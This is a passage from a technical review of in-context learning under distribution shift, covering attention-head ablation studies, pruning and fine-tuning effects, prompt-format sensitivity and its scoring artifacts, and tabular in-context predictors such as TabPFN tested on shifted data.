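The results of keeping and removing the subspace are good evidence that it holds most of what these heads need for copying. Song and colleagues did not test the removal of an equal number of random directions, but the subspace would easily pass that control. A random 5 per cent of directions contains on average only 5 per cent of a matrix's squared size, whereas the subspace consists of the directions along which the induction heads' matrices are largest. A stricter control would take the same number of other heads and remove the directions along which their matrices are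 largest.

The subspace is also large relative to a single head. It has 200 dimensions in Llama2-7B, where each head's scoring matrix has rank at most 128, so removing it could disable a head's scoring completely.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) perturbs activations instead of parameters, but it controls for the size of the perturbation. Noise in a task-related subspace of roughly 70 dimensions lowered accuracy more than equally large noise spread over all directions or confined to directions outside that subspace.

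In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a small transformer's in-context learning depended on three directions in its parameter space. Its in-context accuracy was 0.77 before any deletion and 0.75 when only those three directions were kept. Also removing any one of those three reduced it to between 0.00 and 0.05. Keeping only a fourth direction gave an accuracy of 0.01 in context but 0.99 on associations learned in training, so the two abilities used different directions.

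### Removing whole heads

Crosbie and Shutova measured the effect of removing heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced the output of the top 1 or 3 per cent of induction heads with its average over ordinary text, which removes any information about the current prompt. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

In the repetition task, the model had to tell strings such as X H X H from random letters, using ten examples with the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar". In the word-pair task, it had to tell a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing gives 50 per cent in both. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

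| Model and task | Unchanged | 1% induction heads | 1% random heads | 3% induction heads | 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The damage from removing induction heads depends heavily on the task and the model. Removing about ten of them from Llama-3-8B, or 1 per cent of all its heads, reduced the model's advantage over guessing on the repetition task by 77 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when random heads were removed. The same removal hardly affected performance on the word-pair task. InternLM2-20B lost much less on both tasks when 3 per cent of its induction heads were removed.

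Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on standard language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1 per cent of induction heads cut this improvement by 64 per cent when the task was to separate subjective from objective sentences, while removing random heads cut it by 12 per cent. When the task was to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, removing induction heads made accuracy with examples lower than accuracy without them.

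*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast on synthetic token sequences. With all induction heads removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little or no effect.

### Damage that ordinary prompts conceal

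Song and colleagues removed 50 induction heads from several language models and tested the models on sorting objects into sports, plants and animals. Accuracy barely changed. When they replaced the three category names with arbitrary symbols, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could rely on facts memorized in training when the prompts used the ordinary names. With symbols, a model also has to work out from the examples what each symbol stands for.

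A model can lose the attention heads it needs for unfamiliar prompts and still pass a test on familiar ones. This is the closest link between deleting parameters and shifting prompts.

The pattern is less regular in arithmetic. Song and colleagues gave three models ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems, followed by a new problem. In a second version, symbols replaced the names of people and things, and the numbers were random. The table gives the percentage solved after the removal of about 5 per cent of all heads (50 in the smaller model and 250 in the larger ones):

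| Model and problems | Unchanged | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, ordinary | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Llama2-7B, symbols | 29 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama2-70B, ordinary | 59 | 1 | 50 |
| Llama2-70B, symbols | 87 | 10 | 76 |
| Llama3-70B, ordinary | 89 | 51 | 87 |
| Llama3-70B, symbols | 96 | 51 | 94 |

The symbol version was easier before any heads were removed, because Song and colleagues built it from twelve problems that Llama2-7B could already solve. Removing induction heads hurt the models at least as much on ordinary problems, perhaps because a written solution has to copy its own intermediate results. Only Llama3-70B showed the earlier pattern, and only with 150 induction heads removed, when it solved 86 per cent of the ordinary problems but 61 per cent of those with symbols.

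Removing 100 induction heads cut Llama2-70B's accuracy on ordinary problems from 59 to 21 per cent but did no measurable harm to Llama3-70B. Each figure for ordinary problems comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Which heads cause the loss

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that experiments like these overstate the importance of induction heads. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2 per cent of induction heads and the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads overlapped little or not at all. But the top heads of each kind usually scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other kind's measure. Removing heads with high induction scores can therefore remove some that also encode the task.

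To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of one kind while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other. They tested each model on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect. These accuracies also appear only in plots.

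The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with earlier work. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) found the same division in three more models: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. When larger shares of heads were missing, the last two relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

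Crosbie and Shutova partly address this by blocking only the attention each head would pay to tokens that followed an earlier token similar to the current one, rather than removing the heads. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to 1 per cent of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3 per cent, nearly as far as removing the heads did. But the blocked tokens in that task included the example labels. Todd and colleagues had found that function-vector heads attend mainly to example answers, so blocking the labels would hamper them as well as induction heads.

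The tasks also differ. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks draw on knowledge of words, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found the strongest effects on letter patterns with meaningless labels. Induction heads may matter more for the letter patterns. Repeating those tests with the function-vector heads left intact would show whether this is so.

Removing heads after training also cannot show whether a model needed them to learn. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

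### Compression and fine-tuning

All these interventions show that in-context learning depends on a small part of the network, at least for the tasks tested. The interventions cannot rule out that other parts are also needed, as Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge, and they don't predict how often a deployed model will fail, because nobody normally deletes a model's induction heads before using it. Compression and fine-tuning, however, are routine and do change the parameters.

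Pruning, a form of compression, sets many parameters to zero. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Their main method chose which parameters to delete so that each layer's output changed as little as possible, and adjusted the remaining ones to compensate. The table shows how much they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value:

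| Task | Share of parameters pruned |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts from training | 30% |
| Learning a linear classification rule from examples | 60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts the facts learned in training | 70% |

The classification task resembles the synthetic regression of earlier sections, and a model cannot solve it by remembering facts. The last task also requires the model to use the prompt instead of its memory. So this kind of pruning did not cause the hidden damage that Song and colleagues produced by removing induction heads.

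A model can lose 60 per cent of its parameters harmlessly but be badly damaged by losing 1 per cent of its heads, because this kind of pruning avoids the parameters that matter most, while the head experiments target them. The surviving 40 per cent of a model with 13 billion parameters is still about 5 billion, though Jin and colleagues describe the set of parameters responsible for in-context learning as remarkably small. They also cite earlier work suggesting that pruned networks are less accurate than the originals on out-of-distribution examples, so good results on familiar tasks may not carry over to shifted ones.

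Fine-tuning can impair in-context learning without deleting anything from the parameters. Developers often fine-tune a model to perform a task without examples, which makes prompts shorter and cheaper. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analysed this practice in linear attention models and showed that updating all the attention parameters can impair in-context learning. Updating only the value matrix, which helps determine what a head copies but not where it attends, improved performance without examples and preserved in-context learning. This fits the bridge experiment, in which editing only the scoring matrices disrupted copying.

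According to Lee and colleagues, including prompts with examples in the fine-tuning objective as a safeguard improves in-context learning mainly on the target task and worsens it on tasks absent from fine-tuning. Their experiments on synthetic and real data agreed qualitatively with their theory. Kwon and colleagues showed that fine-tuning with LoRA can also widen the range of tasks a model handles, though their fine-tuning tasks included the missing directions.

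## Language models given unfamiliar tasks or reformatted prompts

Without an exact description of a language model's training text, researchers cannot be sure that training left out a given test direction. Instead, they have either invented tasks so odd that the text is unlikely to include them, or kept ordinary tasks and changed only how the prompt presents them. Both kinds of test have produced large drops in performance in some models, but missing training data is only one possible cause.

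### Rules outside the training class

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained three GPT-2-style models, one on linear rules, one on quadratic rules and one on small random neural networks. They then tested each model on all three kinds of task. The quadratic rules have the form y = w·x², where x² is x with each coordinate squared. The inputs were twenty-dimensional vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution.

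Each model came close to zero error on the kind of task it was trained on. On the other kinds, given enough examples, it did about as well as a rule from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For example, a transformer trained on linear rules fitted a quadratic rule much as linear regression would. Its error peaked at twenty examples, as the error of ordinary least squares does when the answers are noisy.

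Changing the rule from linear to quadratic is as severe as rotating a task subspace by 90°. When inputs are as likely to be positive as negative, x and x² are uncorrelated, so the best linear rule for a quadratic task has every coefficient at zero. Least squares therefore fits the answers as if they were noise, and by the earlier formula for noisy answers, its normalised error would be about 2 after forty examples and 1.25 after a hundred.

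Wang and colleagues found that training on more tasks, up to a million task vectors, did not improve performance on quadratic rules or neural networks, although Raventós and colleagues had found that networks trained on enough linear tasks can handle new ones.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three classes together and tested it on four others, including cubic rules and sums of a linear and a quadratic rule. On each test, it did about as well as the best single-class model. They conclude that in-context learning selects a function class seen in training and fits it to the examples.

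The sums are the most informative case because, by the span rule of Kwon and colleagues, the mixed model should succeed on them. Training covered both the linear and quadratic parts, and a hundred noiseless examples are enough to determine all forty coefficients. A network that used only the quadratic class would miss the linear part, which supplies a quarter of the mean square of the answers. The mixed model apparently selected one class instead of combining the two. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni had also found this behavior, but the polynomial models of Kwon and colleagues did combine their training functions.

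The theory in the paper describes an ideal learner that averages its training tasks. For two groups of training tasks, α and β, the examples change their relative weight by a factor of

exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w).

Ψ_μ is positive if the inputs in the prompt lie closer to the typical inputs of α than to those of β. For long prompts it approaches (D_β − D_α)/2σ², where D_α and D_β are the squared distances from the prompt's average input to the centres of the two groups, and σ² is the variance of the input centres within a group. With D_α = 1, D_β = 4 and σ² = 1, the factor from the inputs alone is e^1.5, or about 4.5. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, Ψ_w is not negative if α fits the examples better. Their numerical check used the ideal learner's formula, so it supports the algebra but doesn't show that trained transformers follow it.

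### New labels and new rules

Language models can classify text even when the labels are meaningless, such as "foo" for positive reviews and "bar" for negative ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't require learning a new task. In their account, the model finds examples that resemble the query according to a rule it already has, then copies their label.

GPT-2-style models were trained on an artificial task in which a linear rule sorted inputs into classes and a random offset, fixed within each prompt, determined which label vector represented each class. Training on more offsets improved performance on labels absent from training. The extra offsets did not help when the test rule was quadratic, even though the correct labels still appeared in the context.

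The pretrained models did no better with new rules. In one test, Llama-3-8B (2024) had to answer with a word's antonym, a capital city or a translation, spelled backwards. It reversed the query more often than it reversed the correct answer, and did either correctly less than a fifth of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reversed words being more common in text than reversed answers. But reversing the query is also easier, because it takes one operation instead of two.

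In the main test, Llama-3-8B had to sort words into ten classes by a random linear rule. The rule used the first 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each word in the model. With up to a thousand examples in the prompt, accuracy stayed close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The model did far better when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs of words and classes and it only had to copy. Llama-2-7B (2023) showed the same contrast.

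As a control, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model on the classification task, and it succeeded, but its word vectors had only twenty numbers each, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. If vectors of that larger size were spread evenly over all directions, ordinary least squares (OLS) would recover only about a quarter of the rule's squared length from a thousand examples, even if the examples gave exact scores instead of class labels. Llama-3-8B failed to learn the rule, but the prompt may have held too little information for any method that did not know which thirty numbers mattered. Running a standard classifier on the same thousand examples would show how much of the failure is due to unfamiliarity.

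A test with ambiguous sentences gives better evidence that the model selects among familiar rules. Each sentence had a sentiment, a topic and a location, and the examples assigned meaningless labels based on one of the three. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers were most accurate when scored by the feature the examples used. This shows that the model could choose among these rules, but not that it can do nothing else.

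Wang and colleagues accept that language models solve many seemingly new tasks, but say the training text may have contained similar ones. That may be true, though it makes their claim hard to test on such models, because any success can count as evidence that the task was familiar.

### The same examples in a different format

Reformatting a prompt preserves the task and all the information in the examples, so a learner that ignored the formatting would perform equally well. The nearest equivalent in regression is a covariate shift.

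Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the loss on 53 tasks. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing capitals, spaces, separators and the numbering of options, and kept the examples and their order fixed. Their measure, the spread, is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. These are some of the larger effects of a single change, in per cent, for Llama-2-7B (2023) with one example in the prompt. Each row is a different task:

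| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4 | 83 |
| Add a space after each double colon | 8 | 64 |
| Number the sentences [A], [B] instead of [I], [II] | 36 | 61 |
| Remove the space after each double colon | 42 | 62 |
| Write "comment" and "answer" without capitals | 61 | 71 |

The first task has four possible labels, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. A score of 4 per cent means the format pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. The second and fourth rows show that the same space can help on one task and hurt on another.

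Typical effects were smaller, with a median spread of 7.5 percentage points over all models and tasks when each task was tested in ten formats. A search through 320 formats with one example per prompt gave a median spread of 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B (2023), with a maximum of 87.6, and a median of 6.4 for GPT-3.5 (2023), with a maximum of 56.2. A spread is a range, so it can only grow as researchers try more formats. More examples, larger models and additional training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

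### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge in *Flaw or Artifact?*, arguing that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates per benchmark, and compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a second language model. Given the question, the reference answer and the reply, this second model judged whether the reply meant the same as the reference answer.

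For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without checking a written reply. One of the twelve templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction gives high probability to "I" as its next word and little to any option letter, so comparing the letters' probabilities at that point may poorly predict the answer it would write. For open questions, scoring by word overlap gives "Fifty years" only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years".

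Using the judge instead of automatic scoring removed most of the variation across templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B (2024) ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, its standard deviation was 0.5 points, and none of the seven models exceeded about 2 points. In a separate test, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so the low variation isn't limited to newer models.

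A lenient judge could also have made the models look stable by accepting wrong answers. To check this, Hua and colleagues had three people mark 3,600 replies, and the majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. On mathematics problems, where the automatic scoring already recognized equivalent expressions, the models showed little sensitivity to prompt changes under either scoring method.

The criticism applies to much of the earlier work by Sclar and colleagues, who mostly scored models by ranking the probabilities of the possible answers. Their own results also show that the scoring method matters. A single formatting change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11 per cent of cases when they ranked probabilities, but in 24 per cent when the reply had to begin with the expected answer.

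### What survives the criticism

Average accuracy can stay the same across templates while many individual answers change, so consistency on each question is the more relevant measure for someone with only one question to ask. If a model gets questions 1 to 40 right under one template and questions 11 to 50 right under another, its accuracy on a hundred questions is 40 per cent both times, but twenty answers have changed between right and wrong. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B (2024) was either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve on only 52 per cent of questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) was consistent on 68 per cent of mathematics problems, though the templates for those also used different worked examples.

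Rankings of similar models also remained uncertain on the hardest questions. Hua and colleagues measured how well model rankings agreed across templates, with 1 for perfect agreement. For four open models on GPQA Diamond, using the judge raised average agreement from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, whose inclusion may have made the overall ranking easier to preserve.

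The critique also doesn't directly address in-context learning. Its printed templates contain no worked examples, except those for mathematics, whereas Sclar and colleagues reformatted prompts with one or five. Repeating their tests with a judge would show how much of the spread remains.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers 140,000 replies from four models, on seven tasks and in five families of formats. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and much of the variation in accuracy depended on whether a program could extract an answer. This supports Hua and colleagues' account of the mechanism, but a badly formatted reply can be more than a scoring problem, because an automated system that reads the reply may reject it.

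*Confidently Wrong*, a July 2026 study of legal reasoning, provides the clearest case that scoring cannot easily explain. It tested GPT-5.4 on yes-or-no questions about contracts, privacy policies and similar texts. With a standard prompt containing worked examples, GPT-5.4's accuracy was between 36 and 67 per cent on five tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded 87 per cent on all five. On one task where about half the correct answers were "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7 per cent of the time with the standard prompt and 45.5 per cent of the time with a simpler prompt without examples. The answers themselves changed, but the simpler prompt both removed the examples and altered the format, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

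Other models have been much steadier. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) asked models to calculate the state of an electrical grid from prompts in four formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5 per cent of the right value in 37 or 38 of 100 cases under every format, and the paper calls this insensitivity to format a robust property of the model. But the model's average error ranged from 0.515 to 0.812 across the formats, so the size of its errors did vary, either with the format or by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with one format in a first set of 50 cases and with another in the set of 100, but each prompt was run only once, so the change may be noise.

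A 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarized in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), found that GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it, and that no format was best in all cases. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that greater capability does not guarantee stable performance on every task.

Reordering the examples can also affect a language model's predictions, although it should be harmless, as it is for OLS. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which reordering changed predictions substantially. This effect is easy to confuse with the effect of choosing different examples, because a new selection usually comes in a new order. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the two by sorting every selection in a standard way, which for classification is by label and then alphabetically. Either the order or the selection can then be varied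 while the other is held fixed.

### Longer arithmetic problems

For a test in *Shattered Compositionality* (January 2026), Zhao, Sharma and colleagues chose fifty problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection of school arithmetic problems. Each problem required adding several quantities. They turned the problems into templates and added between one and six clauses. In one problem, a man sells DVDs to a series of customers, and each new clause adds a few more customers who buy a given number.

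Zhao and colleagues tested ten open models, some of them tuned for instructions, mathematics or reasoning. All ten became less accurate as the number of clauses grew, although the accuracies are plotted, not tabulated. Typical errors included adding up a long list wrongly, counting a term twice and leaving one out. For instance, one model gave the sum of 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 and 6 as 32 instead of 28.

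Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to a mild distribution shift, but longer problems also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model handles each added clause correctly 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, six added clauses reduce its accuracy to 74 per cent of the original level even with no distribution shift. At 99 per cent per clause, accuracy falls to 94 per cent of the original level.

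Some additions also make every step harder. In one original problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, for a total of 260. The longer version adds six more owners, which creates a chain of eight multiplications and a total of 327,720. Another problem asks how long a man spends preparing and cooking omelets. Its longer version adds six minutes of washing up, and it is unclear whether they count toward the answer.

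Separating the explanations would require familiar problems with as many steps and equally large numbers. If the models still made more errors on the unfamiliar problems, shift would be a likely cause. Without this control, the test shows that the models are unreliable on longer calculations but does not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. It also provides little evidence about in-context learning, because none of the printed problems includes worked examples.

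Zhao and colleagues link the errors to those of small transformers that they trained to sort numbers. Those networks sometimes exchanged digits between two numbers, in 6.6 per cent of cases when the digits implied opposite orders and 3.6 per cent when they agreed. Repeated and missing terms in a word problem resemble these exchanges but may have a different cause.

### How far the analogy with subspaces holds

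Reliance on a prior is the idea from regression with the better support in language models. Given the ambiguous sentences, models selected among familiar rules. The sorting test by Song and colleagues also fits, since models without their induction heads managed the task only when the categories kept their ordinary names. GPT-5.4's tendency to say "yes" is harder to place because it could have come from training or from the examples in the prompt.

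The evidence that gaps in training coverage cause these failures is only suggestive. Llama-3-8B failed on a rule that its training text almost certainly lacked, but the prompt gave it little chance of learning that rule. Hill and colleagues' preliminary check with common and rare ciphers did not control the training text either. A proper test would train two language models on the same text, with a whole class of tasks removed for one of them, and compare them on that class. The model trained on the full text would correspond to the unrestricted network in the regression experiments.

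The effect of prompt format may be related to the geometry of subspaces. Sclar and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to recognize a prompt's format from the final activations of Llama-2-7B. It was at least 98 per cent accurate on all 31 tasks they analysed, using only 100 of the 4,096 directions. The spread in performance across formats tended to be larger when the two leading directions separated the formats more easily, with a correlation of 0.42 for prompts with one example. But that accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation in spread, and a format can be easy to recognize without being unfamiliar to the model.

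In the regression experiments, loss rises smoothly with the angle by which the task subspace is rotated, but nothing in these language-model results shows a similar pattern. When Sclar and colleagues made two single changes to a format in succession, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, the same proportion expected from three scores in random order. The number of changes to a format therefore does not predict accuracy.

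## Tabular predictors that learn in context

The deployed systems closest to the regression experiments fill in a missing column of a table. For example, a hospital might have a table of a thousand past patients, one per row, with columns for measurements such as age and blood pressure and a last column for whether the patient had heart disease. Most methods fit a new model to those rows. TabPFN (2023), the transformer whose training data Naim and Asher partly imitated, instead takes the labelled rows as context and a new patient's row as the query. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the developers' report on a later version, lists medical studies that used TabPFN for stroke diagnosis, antibiotic dosing and bleeding risk in children.

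Two kinds of mismatch can make such a system fail. The query rows may differ from the context rows, for example because they come from another hospital, and this harms every method that learns from the context rows. The whole table may also be unlike the artificial tables used to train the transformer, which is a risk only for in-context learners because other methods train from scratch on each table.

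### A training distribution of artificial tables

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, describe how a program generates the training tables. Each table comes from a structural causal model, a network of quantities in which some influence others:

1. The program draws a random network, with a random strength for each link and random functions that combine the influences.
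2. It picks some of the quantities as columns and another one as the target.
3. For each row, it draws fresh random noise and works out every quantity in the network.
4. It hides the target in some rows, and the transformer learns to predict it from the others.

For example, blood pressure might equal half of age plus noise, and heart strain might equal 0.8 times blood pressure plus noise. If the program picks age and blood pressure as input columns and heart strain as the target, the transformer has to infer from the rows how the inputs relate to the target. Helli and colleagues trained each of their models on about 31 million tables.

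These tables play the role of the training subspace. Training pushes the transformer towards the prediction

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where D is the set of labelled rows, x the query and θ one possible causal model. This is the ideal learner from the experiments with caps on a sphere, now averaging over causal models instead of task vectors, so it too gives no weight to a mechanism that never occurs in training. But random causal models are far more varied than a ten-dimensional subspace, and no simple boundary or angle shows whether a real table lies outside them.

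The context and query rows of a training table always come from the same causal model. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied concept shift, point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that TabPFN is therefore designed for rows that match. So the two kinds of mismatch overlap. A query from a new hospital lacks relevant examples, which hurts any method, and it also produces a kind of prompt that was absent from TabPFN's training. Researchers can separate these effects by fitting a conventional model to the same rows and checking whether TabPFN's performance drops more, much as the earlier experiments compared transformers with least squares.

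TabPFN's row limit has risen from 1,000 in the first version to 10,000 in the second, 50,000 in TabPFN-2.5 and a million in TabPFN-3, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). The developers describe TabPFN-3 in *TabPFN-3* (2026), and the newest version has its own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) is an early outside study that uses both versions. TabICL is a rival family of tabular in-context predictors. The tests under shift described below mostly cover TabPFN versions up to 2.6, and none covers 3.5.

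### What standardising the columns removes

Helli and colleagues normalise every column using only the context rows. Normalising usually means subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If blood pressure in the context has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15, a reading of 150 becomes 2. It would still become 2 if the hospital had recorded every pressure in kilopascals instead of millimetres of mercury, because the mean, the standard deviation and the reading would all shrink by the same factor. Rescaling all inputs greatly reduced the accuracy of the network of Garg and colleagues, but normalisation cancels such a change before the transformer receives the table. Tests that enlarge raw inputs, such as Naim and Asher's ten-input test, may therefore exaggerate the danger of a uniform change of units.

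Standardising does not help when only the query rows change. If a new clinic sends its readings in kilopascals, 150 mmHg arrives as 20 and is standardised to −6.7, far from anything in the context. A real change has the same effect, so a patient with a pressure of 180 mmHg is standardised to 4. Standardising also treats each column separately and leaves the correlations between columns unchanged, so it would not have removed the shift to the orthogonal complement that Hill and colleagues tested, which showed mainly in the covariances.

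### New sites, groups and altitudes

Nguyen and colleagues measured the accuracy of TabPFN on 14 datasets, with 1,024 labelled rows as context. Seven were ordinary tables:

| Prediction | Context rows | New rows | Accuracy on rows like the context | Accuracy on new rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary | 82.4% | 66.8% |
| Type of forest | 2,000 to 2,500 metres | above 3,000 metres | 90.4% | 6.9% |
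| Response to a bank's call | May to August 2008 | October and November 2008 | 90.2% | 85.9% |
| Income | one group of US states | another group | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Credit default | university education | graduate school | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Hospital readmission | emergency patients | planned admissions | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Income in 1994 | men | women | 82.0% | 91.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues say drops of less than about five percentage points may be sampling noise, so only the first two rows show clear harm. The other seven datasets were images and texts that separate networks had converted into columns of numbers. Five of those showed clear drops, ranging from 7 to 28 points.

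The collapse on forests probably has a simpler cause than the abrupt failures in synthetic regression, which it resembles. The species that dominate above 3,000 metres are likely to be rare or absent below 2,500, and no method can learn to recognize a type of forest from rows that don't contain it. There are seven types of forest, so random guessing would score 14 per cent.

Accuracy can also rise after a large change in the inputs. Fewer women than men had high incomes in the 1994 data, so the answer "low income" was right more often for women. Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this point for when every kind of row in the new population also occurred in the old one. The change in accuracy then depends only on whether the cases the model gets wrong become more or less common. Suppose a model is wrong for 40 per cent of rural patients and 5 per cent of urban ones. If the rural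 share grows from a tenth to a half, the error rate rises from 8.5 to 22.5 per cent. If the rural share shrinks instead, the error rate falls.

Nguyen and colleagues did not fit trees or linear models to the same rows, so the 16-point drop in accuracy between Cleveland and Hungary may be a weakness of TabPFN, or it may occur with any model applied from one hospital to another.

### Whether conventional methods lose less

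Helli and colleagues did run conventional methods on the same data, on ten real datasets that changed over time. They fitted each method to earlier periods, then tested it on held-out rows from those periods and on later ones. Their main score, ROC AUC, is roughly the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With no column for time, the scores were:

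| Method | Same periods | Later periods | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TabPFN | 0.882 | 0.820 | 0.062 |
| CatBoost | 0.856 | 0.794 | 0.062 |

CatBoost builds gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. TabPFN kept its lead over CatBoost in later periods but was no more robust. The best later-period scores of two other tree methods, XGBoost and LightGBM, were 0.795 and 0.778. On these small datasets, drift over time did not expose a weakness specific to in-context learning.

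*Beyond IID* (2026), a much broader comparison, is less favourable to in-context models. It compared TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and a third in-context model with eight conventional methods, including trees, neural networks and linear models, on 142 datasets. Some datasets held out random rows for testing, some held out later periods, and some held out entire groups, such as all rows from one hospital or customer. The in-context models won on half the datasets and drew on another fifth, but clearly lost on 42 (30%).

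After adjusting for dataset size, *Beyond IID* found that only very large tables and held-out groups had a significant effect on how the best in-context model ranked. Before the adjustment, in-context models also appeared to do badly on later periods, but 57 per cent of the time-based datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others.

The result on groups suggests that in-context models perform worse on new sites than conventional models do. However, the conventional methods were tuned and ensembled, while the in-context models ran with default settings. TabPFN-2.6 also improved substantially when the researchers turned off their special treatment of the column that identifies the group, so the benchmark probably understates its performance on grouped data. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, so they have no obvious reason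 to exaggerate its losses.

The benchmark ranks methods under shift but does not report how much accuracy each one loses because of it. A method can lose a lot of accuracy and still rank first if the others lose as much. Measuring how much more in-context models lose than other methods would require each method's score on familiar and on new rows of the same dataset.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, found TabPFN v2 a good choice for small tables with balanced classes when only the inputs had shifted. Its performance fell substantially when the rule linking inputs to answers changed, and they still recommend tree-based models for general use. The fall in performance fits the concept-shift results from regression, although those results would not explain a larger loss than tree-based models suffer.

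*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine in-context models, including TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, on three datasets. ROC AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 from familiar to shifted rows. The drops were largest for predicting lead in children's blood across levels of household poverty, and smallest for predicting voter turnout in the southern United States from data on other regions. The study included no conventional methods for comparison, and one of its three test sets of familiar rows had only 278 rows, which leaves a sampling error of roughly 0.03.

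Loza and colleagues also conclude that training on real tables gives no extra robustness. They count TabPFN and TabFM, a Google model, as trained on real tables. But they also describe TabFM's training tables as synthetic, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* lists the main TabPFN versions as trained on synthetic data too. The comparison therefore can't show how training on real tables affects robustness.

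### Training for drift

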